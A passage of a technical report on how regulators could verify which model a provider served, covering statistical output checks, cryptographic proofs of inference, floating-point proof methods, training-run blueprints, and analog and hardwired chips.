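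Karvonen and colleagues left the HuggingFace runs out of their main set of honest results for that model, because accepting so much variation would also have meant accepting an 8-bit cache. When they put those runs back, DiFR could still detect 4-bit weights but had difficulty with the 8-bit cache. The averages alone would not have distinguished the 4-bit copy from the honest runs. DiFR probably detected it partly because it more often produced tokens that the reference model's sampling rules would have excluded.

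The verifier did much better on the two smaller models, losing almost no accuracy when it pooled different GPUs and software. Karvonen and colleagues don't know whether the larger model's problem comes from its mixture-of-experts design or from the serving software. If it's the design, the problem could be serious for frontier services that use such models. None of the DiFR tests used a model with more than 30 billion weights.

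A verifier can keep the tolerance narrow by checking each answer on the same type of chip that produced it. This restored strong results on the 30-billion-parameter model and allowed smaller internal records. To detect an 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999, Activation-DiFR needed about 0.3 bytes per token when the company and the verifier both used H200s, and 7.25 bytes when the company used an A100 and the verifier an H200.

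Matching the hardware is harder when a service runs on GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips. The regulator would need access to all three, with a working copy of the model for each, and would have to know which chip handled each request. Even with matching hardware, comparing outputs from analog chips would require a tolerance, because two runs on the same chip can differ.

Otherwise the regulator has to decide which differences don't matter. Karvonen and colleagues suggest choosing a small change the verifier will accept, such as an 8-bit cache, and flagging anything that diverges more than that. This is simpler than collecting honest runs from every set-up. But it makes the 8-bit cache permissible by definition, so the regulator should first check that the model is still safe with one.

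## Cryptographic proofs of inference

To re-run samples, a verifier needs the model's weights, which the companies behind Claude and Gemini don't release. With a cryptographic proof, the verifier doesn't need them. The company publishes a commitment to its weights and supplies a file with an answer that lets anyone check that those weights produce that answer from that prompt. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

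Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

y = F(W, x, r),

where y is the answer, W the committed weights, x the prompt, r the seed for any random choices, and F the exact calculation. The guarantee rests on cryptographic assumptions and not on a key inside a chip. The proof also stays valid, so a regulator could check it months later.

### From weights to proof

Systems differ in detail, but most follow these steps:

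1. The company commits to the weights, often with the root of a Merkle tree.
2. It writes the model as equations over whole numbers. The first output of the toy matrix becomes 10 = 2×4 + 1×2. Rounding can become an equation too: to round 22/4 to the nearest whole number, find q and s such that 22 + 2 = 4q + s, with s between 0 and 3. The only solution is q = 6, s = 0. Harder functions become lookups in a fixed table.
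3. It runs the model and commits to the intermediate results, which together form the trace.
4. It produces a proof that the trace satisfies the equations.
5. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

The verifier saves work in step 5 by checking random combinations of the equations. In the toy example, the matrix rows are (2, 1) and (3, 5), the input is (4, 2) and the outputs are 10 and 22. Suppose the verifier draws the random numbers 7 and 3. It combines the outputs into 7×10 + 3×22 = 136. Combining the rows the same way gives (23, 22), and multiplying that by the input gives 23×4 + 22×2, which is also 136. If the company had reported 21 instead of 22, the first total would have been 133 and the check would have failed. With random numbers from a large enough range, a wrong result almost never passes.

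Many systems use a more elaborate version called sumcheck. The company supplies the combined values, with evidence that they match its commitments, so the verifier never handles the full matrix. The software derives the random numbers from a hash of what the company has already committed to, so the company can't choose convenient ones.

The arithmetic is modulo a large prime, so numbers start again from zero when they reach it. Modulo 7, for example, 10 and 3 are the same number, so an equation can hold even though the real result is wrong. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, and much of the work in Sable goes into keeping every quantity small enough to prevent this.

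Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that proofs of this kind would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses, so Sable suits open models.

To answer the March-and-April question, the regulator also has to know that the committed weights are the ones it evaluated. A company could prove that the evaluation answers came from the weights in the same commitment. Researchers have demonstrated such verifiable evaluations for small networks.

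### What proofs cost

In late 2025, cryptographic proofs of inference looked too slow to be practical for large models. Karvonen and colleagues cited about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B on a 2025 system, apparently *ZKTorch*, a compiler that turns many kinds of model into proofs. They also cited 803 seconds for a single pass through a 13-billion-weight model with zkLLM, a 2024 system. At that rate, with one pass per token, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. Proofs for small models were already much faster. According to Solberg, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved GPT-2 inference in about 22 seconds on a CPU.

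Newer systems wait until the answer is finished and prove all its tokens together. The largest demonstration is of FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and introduced in November in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), one H100 proves 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 requests.

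The table sets FlashProve beside Sable and a timing of zkLLM from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| System and date of figures | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, March 2026 | Llama 2 7B | 388 s for the inference | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | About 59 s for one 1,024-token request; 221–226 s for 24 | 18.8 MB | 17–21 s |
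| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s |

FlashProve also needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, but one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Producing its proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the same model with ordinary software. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as Sable's own serving software, and Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. These overheads are too high for a busy service to prove every answer, but low enough for an auditor to request proofs of a sample.

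Long conversations are a bigger difficulty. FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens per request and Sable's longest published proof covers 16,384, while some commercial models accept more than a million. The work in attention grows with the square of the length, and at 16,384 tokens it accounts for about half of Sable's work. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that context length affected proving time for GPT-2 far more than the precision of the weights did. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), which measured six provers, found that the operation requiring the most computation varies with the proof system and the input length, so a chip that speeds up one operation may not help much overall.

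Methods that need less computation have other drawbacks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that opens a few randomly chosen paths through the trace. On Llama 2 7B, committing to the trace takes 5.8 milliseconds and the client's check takes 12.4 milliseconds, but the guarantee is weaker and each proof reveals some of the weights. *Maverick* (2026), a protocol that shares its name with the Llama model, lets a client send matrix multiplications to a server and check the results. The server does no extra work, but the client has to store part of the model.

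### Does the chip still matter?

A company with a mixed service could answer a request on a TPU, generate the proof on an H100 the next day, and let the regulator check it on an ordinary CPU. The check needs no signature from Google or NVIDIA, so two states that distrusted each other's chip makers could still accept the same proof. The company could also use proofs for the 40% of requests that went to chips without attestation.

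The argument is sound only if the calculation in the proof matches the one that produced the served answer. Most services use floating-point numbers, often in a 16-bit format called BF16, but most proof systems use whole numbers. Solberg compared the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B with the BF16 original on a standard set of Wikipedia text. Both versions ranked the same next token highest at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of text and 9.4% on another.

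If 6.8% of tokens differed independently between the BF16 model and the whole-number version, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token answers would match throughout. An honest company that served the BF16 model but tried to prove the whole-number version exactly would therefore fail on most of its answers.

According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default covers a single token, the most likely one after the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply but accepts tokens other than the most likely one, which again raises the question of how much tolerance is safe. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling at all.

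The cleanest solution is to serve the whole-number model. Adding whole numbers in a different order doesn't change the total, so in principle a GPU and a TPU running the same whole-number model would agree exactly. The model would lose some quality, though for two Qwen3 models Solberg measured a loss of at most 1.6 percentage points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The company would also have to replace its floating-point software on every type of chip, and Solberg's timings all come from one NVIDIA GPU. Since a fixed program converts the BF16 weights, the whole-number model would count as a declared derivation, and the regulator should evaluate it in March.

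Even an exact proof does not show where the computation ran. The company might have generated the answer with a small model and then run the approved model to build the proof. If the proof covers every token exactly, this does no harm, because the approved model would have given the same answer. But a treaty partner who wanted to know what a data centre's chips were doing would need other evidence.

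The verifier also has to trust the checking software, but can inspect it. Anthropic used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify the FlashProve protocol, and also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system.

### Proving floating-point arithmetic

Song (2026), an independent researcher, objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a whole-number model "is not what runs". Song's system leaves the service's floating-point software unchanged. It records intermediate results while the model runs, commits to them afterwards, and proves randomly chosen blocks of the calculation. Each block's output has to fall within a rounding tolerance for that operation. The tolerance stays narrow because each block starts from the service's own recorded inputs, so errors from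 earlier layers don't accumulate.

The system applies a strict tolerance to each block, but by default it guarantees catching a provider only if blocks that make up at least half of the computation are outside that tolerance. Each sample then has at least an even chance of hitting a bad block, so the chance that 105 samples all miss is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly every block bad. In one measurement, quantising all the matrix multiplications made 68% of the computation bad, also above the threshold. A provider that cut corners on 40% could pass every time. Lowering the threshold to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and require about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof.

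Tests on five models produced no false alarms in about 3.8 million checks. But the main complete proof, which took 450 seconds of GPU time, was for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. Song also found that on long inputs a provider might save a third to a half of the computation by skipping parts that barely affect the result, while staying within the tolerance.

Song's tolerances depend on how the hardware rounds each operation, and the published measurements are from NVIDIA GPUs. A service on TPUs or Trainium would need tolerances that fit those chips, and one on analog chips would need much looser ones. None of the papers on these systems reports a test on an analog chip.

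Another approach is to prove that the hardware rounded correctly. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, all stored as whole numbers, and writes equations for how the hardware should multiply, add and round them. It estimates about 90 equations for each pair of one multiplication and one addition. Applying one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix to one token would need about 1.5 billion equations, so the method checks a random sample of the outputs.

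Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' equations follow the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic and add the products one at a time. Hawkeye showed that NVIDIA's tensor cores round and add in their own ways. Equations that don't match the particular chip's arithmetic could therefore reject an honestly computed result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list support for different chip architectures as an open problem.

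Other work addresses the same mismatch. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025) cites ZIP, a system that handles standard 64-bit floating-point numbers, which are far more precise than those language models normally use. *TAO* (2025) proposes checking floating-point networks with an explicit tolerance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also see promise in a version of sumcheck for approximate calculations, but nobody has yet made it work for floating-point matrix multiplication in their design.

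### A blueprint for training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues apply their method to training and regard the gap between whole-number proofs and floating-point hardware as acceptable for inference. Song's objection applies only if the company serves the floating-point model, since there is no gap if it serves the whole-number one.

Under one blueprint, the developer commits to its training data, starting weights and architecture before training begins. During training, the GPUs hash selected intermediate results at every step, and a device on the network independently hashes the traffic between servers. An auditor later picks a step and some random entries. The developer repeats that step from stored weights and proves that the entries are correct. If at least 1% of entries are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random samples miss all of them is at most about 1 in 10²⁰.

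They project that this would add 2% to 10% overhead to training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the overhead comes from making training repeatable bit for bit, which added 1.6% to 8.2% in tests on a 7-billion-weight model with eight H100s. They estimate another 0.5% to 1.5% for hashing, assuming better software than they have now. Hashing with their current software adds 1.6% to 3.3%, which would bring the total to roughly 3% to 12%. Both totals exclude the extra overhead when GPUs in one server split up a single matrix multiplication, where existing repeatable methods lose 64% to 89% of the bandwidth between chips.

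The 36-month timetable for a deployable proof of concept, which runs to mid-2029, is less certain than the overhead estimate because it depends on progress on thirteen open problems. The riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight, for a model with at least a million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say nobody has demonstrated one and that failure would force them to redesign the protocol. They cite a system that proved one step of adapter training on a 13-billion-weight model, using whole-number arithmetic. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), published in October, reports 15.7 to 130.6 seconds of proving for a 512-token training challenge on models of up to 13 billion weights, which makes the timetable somewhat more believable. But the blueprint doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across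 several data centres, all of which matter for frontier models.

If the blueprint worked, it would show that a final set of weights came from a declared training run. The regulator in April would still need separate evidence that those weights produced the answers the public received.

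## Analog and in-memory chips

Hashes, exact re-runs and cryptographic proofs all need weights that are exact numbers. Digital in-memory chips store weights this way, but analog chips don't.

### Digital chips with exact weights

IBM's NorthPole is a digital chip that holds its weights in SRAM. Each card has 192 MB, according to *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026), so a language model needs many cards. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (2025) describes a system running Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct, an open IBM model with 8 billion weights, at 4 bits per weight. The weights alone take up about 4 GB and fill roughly 20 cards. With 28 requests running at once, the system produced a new token for each request every 2.8 milliseconds.

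Corsair, the commercial chip from d-Matrix, has more memory. In slides for the Hot Chips conference, d-Matrix (2025) lists 2 GB of SRAM per card and 16 GB per server. A server can therefore hold 32 billion 4-bit weights in SRAM, and a model with a trillion such weights would need at least 32 servers. Each card also has 256 GB of slower memory, so a verifier would have to know which memory the weights come from.

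Some chips with SRAM also reuse the same memory for different parts of a model. They load one block of weights, use it, and replace it with the next (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026, *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*). Reading the SRAM at any one moment would then show only part of the model.

These are practical problems, and a verifier with a trustworthy way to read the bits could still hash them. The hash would usually have to match that of a converted file rather than the original. Corsair, for instance, uses block floating point, a format in which a group of numbers shares one exponent, so a 16-bit model has to be converted before it can run on the chip.

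Kashif and colleagues are more pessimistic about neuromorphic (brain-inspired) chips, because the chips' weights keep changing as they learn. But this objection doesn't apply to NorthPole, which they count as neuromorphic, because it runs ordinary language models with fixed 4-bit weights.

PICO-RAM, a research chip on which Karfakis and Gupta based one of their simulations, is partly digital and partly analog. It stores weights as bits in SRAM but adds up the products as electric charge. A verifier could in principle check the stored weights exactly, but would have to allow for small errors in the chip's results.

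### How an analog chip multiplies

Fully analog chips differ in how they store each weight. *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices* (Spoon, Tsai and colleagues, 2021) describes two common kinds of memory cell. Phase-change memory contains a material that conducts well as a crystal and poorly as a glass, and heat switches it between the two. In resistive memory (RRAM or ReRAM), a conducting filament between two electrodes grows or shrinks. Flash memory stores the weight as trapped electric charge, and an optical computer can store it as the amount of light a pixel lets through.

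The earlier toy matrix, with rows (2, 1) and (3, 5), and its input (4, 2) show how a phase-change chip multiplies. The scaling rule and the maximum conductance of 25 microsiemens (µS) come from *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2019). The voltages are illustrative.

1. The software converts each weight to a target conductance, G = W × G_max/W_max. The largest weight is 5, so one unit of weight becomes 5 µS, and the four targets are 10, 5, 15 and 25 µS.
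2. A controller writes the cells. It applies an electrical pulse, measures the conductance, and repeats until the cell is close to its target.
3. A digital-to-analog converter turns the inputs 4 and 2 into 0.2 and 0.1 volts.
4. On the first line, 10 µS × 0.2 V gives 2 microamps and 5 µS × 0.1 V gives 0.5, and the wire adds them to make 2.5. On the second line, 3 and 2.5 add up to 5.5.
5. An analog-to-digital converter measures each total. Here 0.25 microamps stands for one unit, so the results are 10 and 22.

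The chip does all the multiplications in a block at once. For models that fit on the chip, Karfakis and Gupta cite projections of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an NVIDIA A100.

Each block of memory cells is small, so a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix needs 64 of the simulated 512-by-512 blocks, and digital circuits add the partial results. Other digital circuits handle attention, because it multiplies numbers that depend on the prompt and so can't be stored in the cells in advance. An analog chip for language models is therefore partly an ordinary digital computer, and a verifier has to check that computer's software too.

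### Noise

The first error occurs when the controller writes weights to the cells. Joshi and colleagues tested a chip with a million phase-change cells, and the conductances typically missed their targets by about 0.94 µS. In the toy example that is almost 0.2 units of weight, so a cell meant to hold a 2 would often hold 1.8 or 2.2. The controller also failed to bring 0.9% of the cells close enough to their targets before it stopped adjusting them.

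Reading adds another error, because the current through a cell fluctuates even when the cell has not been rewritten. Conductance also changes with temperature, which Joshi and colleagues call a critical issue for all analog in-memory hardware.

The converters add rounding errors. A 4-bit converter has only 16 levels. If they run from 0 to 45 in steps of 3, the toy results 10 and 22 come out as 9 and 21. A narrower range would have finer steps but would cut off large results. More precise converters are possible, but *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) notes that the power and area analog circuits need rise exponentially with their precision.

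They also point out that the noise differs from chip to chip. A verifier who had carefully measured one chip would still not know exactly how another behaved. Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022) found in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* that their IBM chip was about as precise overall as a digital chip with 3- to 4-bit weights.

### Drift and recalibration

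A phase-change cell also loses conductance over time, roughly according to

G(t) = G₀ (t/t₀)^(−ν),

where G₀ is the conductance at time t₀ after writing and ν is the drift exponent. Suppose ν is 0.05 and t₀ is one second. After 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, the cell keeps 100,000^(−0.05) of its conductance, which is about 56%. The loss slows down a great deal after that. Falling by the same proportion again would take another 100,000-fold increase in time, to more than 300 years.

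Measured exponents are close to this. Joshi and colleagues found an average ν of about 0.06, which would leave 50% of the conductance after the same interval. *Supervised Learning in Spiking Neural Networks with Phase-Change Memory Synapses* (2019) used an effective value of 0.035, which would leave 67%. In resistive memory, by contrast, the spread of conductances widens with the logarithm of time, with a further variation of about 5% between devices, according to the model that *VeRA+* (2026) takes from IBM's simulation software.

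Uncorrected drift can quickly ruin a network's accuracy. Joshi and colleagues stored the 361,722 weights of a small image classifier on their chip and simulated the rest of the network in software. On a test with ten categories, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.75% to 10%, the level of random guessing, within about 1,000 seconds. According to the formula, the cells had lost only about a fifth of their conductance since the first measurement, but the weakened signals no longer passed properly through the layers.

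The usual remedy is recalibration, which rescales the outputs without reprogramming the cells. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (Rasch, Mackin and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Right after programming, the chip runs known test inputs, and software records the total size of the outputs. Later, the chip runs the same inputs again and multiplies all its outputs by the ratio of the old total to the new one.

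In the toy example, the outputs first total 10 + 22 = 32. If they later fall to 5.6 and 12.3, multiplying them by 32/17.9, or about 1.79, restores them to 10 and 22. But every cell drifts at a slightly different rate, and a single factor can correct only the average loss. If the outputs fall to 5.9 and 12.0 instead, the same factor gives 10.5 and 21.5. Even so, this kind of correction kept the image classifier's accuracy above 92.6% for a day. A more elaborate method, which updates further settings using 2,600 training images, kept it above 93.5%.

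Recalibration complicates verification because it changes correction factors that affect every output. These factors are digital, so software can record and hash them, but the hash would change with each recalibration. An operator can also refresh the chip by rewriting every cell, which removes the accumulated drift but introduces new write errors.

### Language models on analog hardware

Experiments on real analog chips have used small networks. In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (2023), Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues ran a speech model with 45 million weights on more than 140 million phase-change cells. Their chips had no digital computing cores, so some auxiliary work ran elsewhere. Karfakis and Gupta cite a 2025 demonstration of ALBERT, a compact language model, on an analog chip of the same 14-nanometre generation.

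Commercial analog chips are no larger. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reports that TetraMem has finished designing its MLX300 chip and sent it for manufacture. It will hold up to 64 million 4-bit weights, for audio, vision and small language models. A model with a trillion weights would need more than 15,000 of these chips. An earlier experimental chip from TetraMem, SK hynix and the University of Southern California saved energy, but *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency* (Shilov, 2026) says the team didn't demonstrate the chip's full potential.

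Researchers test larger models by simulating the analog hardware on digital computers. Büchel and colleagues, most of them at IBM, applied noise measured on the 64-core chip to two open models, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion weights) and Llama 3.2 1B. The noise from writing the weights alone lowered the average score across nine tests by 8.0 percentage points for Phi-3-mini and 9.8 for Llama. Phi-3-mini's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 79.9% to 58.5%.

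They then trained both models to tolerate the noise. Each original model generated 20 billion tokens of text, and a copy learned to imitate the original. During this training, the software added random errors to the copy's weights and trimmed the largest weights. This took about 230 hours on 96 GPUs for Phi-3-mini. The resulting "analog foundation models" lost 3.8 and 4.6 points under the noise, even with 8-bit converters included. Because their weights are new, the regulator would have to evaluate them separately.

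Karfakis and Gupta's method avoids retraining. One very large weight sets the scale for its whole block and squeezes the other weights into a small part of the conductance range, where a given error does more harm. To prevent this, they multiply the weight matrix by fixed rotation matrices that spread large values over many cells, and digital circuits undo the rotation afterwards. With perfect arithmetic, the result would be the same as without the rotation. They also subtract the average input beforehand and restore its contribution digitally.

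In a simulation of resistive memory with 6-bit output converters one day after programming, Phi-4, which has 14 billion weights, scored 27.0% on four multiple-choice tests without the method, close to guessing, and 72.2% with it. The digital original scored 74.4%. Smaller models recovered less well. This approach suits verification better than retraining does, because a company could declare the rotations and someone else could recompute the target weights from the original file.

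Other designs mix analog and digital parts. *CHIPSMORE* (Chong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a chip with analog resistive memory and digital SRAM units, and reports up to 2.38 times the throughput of an H100 on Mistral-7B.

Light can also do the multiplication. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine built at Microsoft with 16 tiny lamps and 16 light detectors. Light from each lamp spreads over a row of pixels, each pixel dims it according to a weight, and the detectors add up the light in each column. Analog electronics process the sums and feed them back to the lamps. This repeats until the signals settle, which takes about nine rounds of 20 nanoseconds each.

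The machine holds 256 weights, or 4,096 if it runs 16 small networks in turn. It classified images of digits and clothing, and with 256 weights its labels matched those of a digital simulation on 99.8% of the test inputs. This is encouraging for checking optical hardware by re-running its work, but an image label has ten possible values, whereas a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step. Tasks with continuous outputs were more sensitive to noise and needed up to 11 repeated runs for a smooth result. Kalinin and colleagues envision machines with 100 million to 2 billion weights, using 50 to 1,000 optical modules.

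| Work | Number of weights | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | 361,722 | Real cells, rest in software | 93.75% on small images, against 93.87% in software |
| Ambrogio and colleagues | 45 million | Real chips | Speech transcription without retraining for the chip |
| Kalinin and colleagues | 256 to 4,096 | Real optical machine | Labels matched a digital simulation on 99.8% of inputs at 256 weights |
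| Büchel and colleagues | About 1 and 3.8 billion | Simulation | Loss of 4.6 and 3.8 points after retraining |
| Karfakis and Gupta | Up to 14 billion | Simulation | Loss of 2.2 points for the largest model, without retraining |

These systems are far from frontier scale. A trillion-weight model is about 70 times the size of the largest simulated one and about 22,000 times the size of the speech model run on real chips. Büchel and colleagues think that memory stacked in three dimensions could eventually hold models with trillions of weights, but the published evidence for language models of even a few billion weights comes from simulation.

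### The same file can behave differently

Safety tests by Büchel and colleagues produced the most worrying result for an auditor. The researchers repeated each test with ten random draws of write noise, which amounts to programming the chip ten times from the same file. Without noise, the original Phi-3-mini refused 82% of harmful prompts. With noise, it refused 73.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points between draws. Its score on the mathematics problems varied by 8.1 points.

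So two chips loaded with identical files could differ noticeably in how often they refuse a dangerous request. This supports the concern in *Aligned but Fragile* that generic noise may weaken safety behaviour, at least for a model not prepared for analog hardware. The retrained version did better, refusing 80.7% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Llama 3.2 1B refused slightly more harmful prompts with noise than without it, so noise doesn't always reduce refusals. A regulator would still want test results from several chips, or from the same chip after several refreshes.

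### What a hash can cover

Much of an analog system is digital, and ordinary attestation could in principle measure those parts. A hash can identify the file of target weights the company sends for programming, the firmware of the controller that writes the cells, and the program that runs attention and the other digital steps. It can also identify the correction factors in use at a given time. For the optical computer, it could cover the 9-bit numbers that set the pixels.

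None of this establishes what the cells hold now. This is a bigger problem than on a GPU because phase-change and resistive cells keep their contents when the power is off, so a chip can start up with a model already in place. There may be no loading step during which software could hash the weights, and measuring the current firmware doesn't show which firmware wrote the cells earlier.

Reading the cells back doesn't produce a usable hash either, even if each reading is rounded to the nearest level to recover the intended digits. Joshi and colleagues put the effective precision of their cells at roughly 4 bits, or 16 levels. Over a range of 25 µS, those levels are about 1.7 µS apart. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.94 µS, more than a third of the cells would round to the wrong level.

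The remaining option is to compare outputs, with a tolerance for analog noise. Büchel and colleagues found that the noise reduced their retrained models' accuracy about as much as rounding the weights to 4 bits. A tolerance wide enough to accept the correct model on an analog chip might therefore also accept a 4-bit copy, a substitution that DiFR could detect on NVIDIA GPUs. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a verifier can tell two language models apart on analog hardware.

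Adapters further complicate verification. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in memory computing using low rank adapters*, a 2024 IBM paper, keeps the analog weights fixed and changes the model's task with small external adapters. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) write the adapter's updates to analog devices as well, so even the adapter has no exact digital value to hash.

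### Published security work

Most security research on in-memory chips deals with problems other than identifying which model ran. Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, survey attacks that leak secrets or cause faults, malicious circuits hidden in the hardware, and defences against them. They find that materials scientists rarely analyse attacks, while software security researchers often ignore how the new devices behave. Many studies of the devices report noise or variability without stating what an attacker knows or can do. Researchers have therefore done little to explore how variability, noise and imperfect retention affect security, and these properties matter most for identifying a model.

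Some work addresses trust in the hardware. *PIM-Enclave* (2021) proposes bringing confidential computation inside memory, and *Enabling Low-Cost Secure Computing on Untrusted In-Memory Architectures* (2025) concerns in-memory hardware that the user doesn't trust. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) cites research on secure ways to map weights onto memristors, the family of devices that includes resistive memory. However, no one seems to have published an attestation or secure boot method that covers the analog weights.

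Device fingerprints are better developed. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, uses the small manufacturing variations that make every chip different. The maker sends the chip inputs, called challenges, and records the responses. A verifier can later send one of those challenges and compare the response with the recorded one. According to *In-materio neuromimetic devices* (2020), the chip can derive a secret key from its physical structure, so it doesn't have to store one in memory. Copying the structure would take too much time and money to be practical.

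The variability that makes analog cells hard to hash can help identify a chip. *Highly-Secure Physically Unclonable Cryptographic Primitives* (Nili, Adam and colleagues, 2016) describes a prototype built from memristor arrays, with more than 10¹⁹ possible challenge-response pairs. However, *An overview of memristive cryptography* (2019) warns that larger systems of this kind become unstable as the temperature changes.

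A physical unclonable function (PUF) could help a verifier confirm that a response came from a particular chip, much as the key in an NVIDIA GPU's fuses does. It wouldn't show which model the chip was running, because a company could write different weights into the chip after showing it to a regulator.

A watermark, a hidden mark in a model's weights or behaviour that its owner can later detect, identifies the model more directly. To be useful here, it would have to survive write errors, drift and recalibration. Sorrentino and colleagues list watermarking among the less explored security questions for neuromorphic hardware.

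## Chips with the model built into the circuit

The factory fixes a hardwired chip's weights as exact digital values, so unlike an analog chip's weights, they don't drift and the owner can't rewrite them. If such a chip can run only one model, a verifier might not have to check which model file it loaded. How far that works depends on how much of the model the factory has fixed.

### Fixed architecture or fixed weights

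Some specialised chips fix only the model's architecture. Sohu, from the American start-up Etched, has circuits built around the data flow of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, count it among the chips that still treat weights as changeable data. For verification, such a chip therefore belongs in the same category as GPUs and TPUs. A regulator who knew that a service ran on Sohu would learn very little about which model it used, since the approved model and any likely substitute are both transformers.

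Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic*, describe two ways to build an image generator that so far exists only as a synthesised and simulated circuit. Keeping the weights in registers would let one chip run any model with the same architecture, but it would need 6.8 to 11 times as much logic as hardwiring them, plus memory for the weights themselves. Designers hardwire a model mainly for savings like these, and any benefit to a verifier is a side effect.

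### Taalas's HC1 and HC2

The best-known hardwired chip is the HC1, which Taalas announced in February 2026 with Llama 3.1 8B in its mask ROM. Ljubisa Bajic, the company's chief executive, told The Next Platform that a single transistor can store four bits and do the associated multiplication, but wouldn't explain how. The chip has 53 billion transistors and an area of 815 mm², close to the largest a factory can print in one piece. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) calls it a test chip and reports nearly 17,000 tokens per second. Taalas says this is 73 times as fast as an NVIDIA H200, at a tenth of the power.

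The weights in the HC1 differ from the ones Meta published. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, quotes Taalas describing them as "aggressively quantized", with a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit values. The next generation is due to use 4-bit values.

To make a chip for a different model, Taalas changes two metal layers out of more than a hundred. It says customers can go from finished weights to working cards in two months. Its vice president of products, Paresh Kharya, told The Next Platform that training a model costs about 100 times as much as having a reasonable volume of chips made for it.

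The successor, HC2, is meant to hold about 20 billion weights per chip, so a model with a trillion weights would fill about 50 chips. In February, Taalas expected to have a 20-billion-weight model on a chip by the summer. In August, SiliconANGLE still described that capacity as a target, and it isn't clear whether HC2 has shipped since.

AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, and 박 reported in November that the purchase was complete.

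### Two research designs

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes cheap hardwired chips for consumer devices. The chips replace general multipliers with circuits that each multiply by one fixed number. Doubling a binary number only shifts its bits one place, which takes wiring but no logic gates. To multiply by 5, a circuit shifts the bits two places, which gives four times the number, and then adds the original number. Li estimates that a unit that multiplies by a fixed weight and adds the result to a running total needs 243 gates, compared with 1,180 for a general one.

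Nobody has made this chip. Li modelled it in software and tried small pieces on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture. On a single artificial neuron with 64 inputs, hardwiring reduced the logic by 45%. But the hardwired version of a complete network with 16,384 weights needed more than three times the FPGA's capacity, while a conventional version used about a fifth of it. Li concludes that the design needs a custom chip. That may be right, but the estimates for whole language models remain largely untested. For TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, Li's area formula gives 850 mm², but Li uses 520 mm², assuming that optimisation will shrink the circuit.

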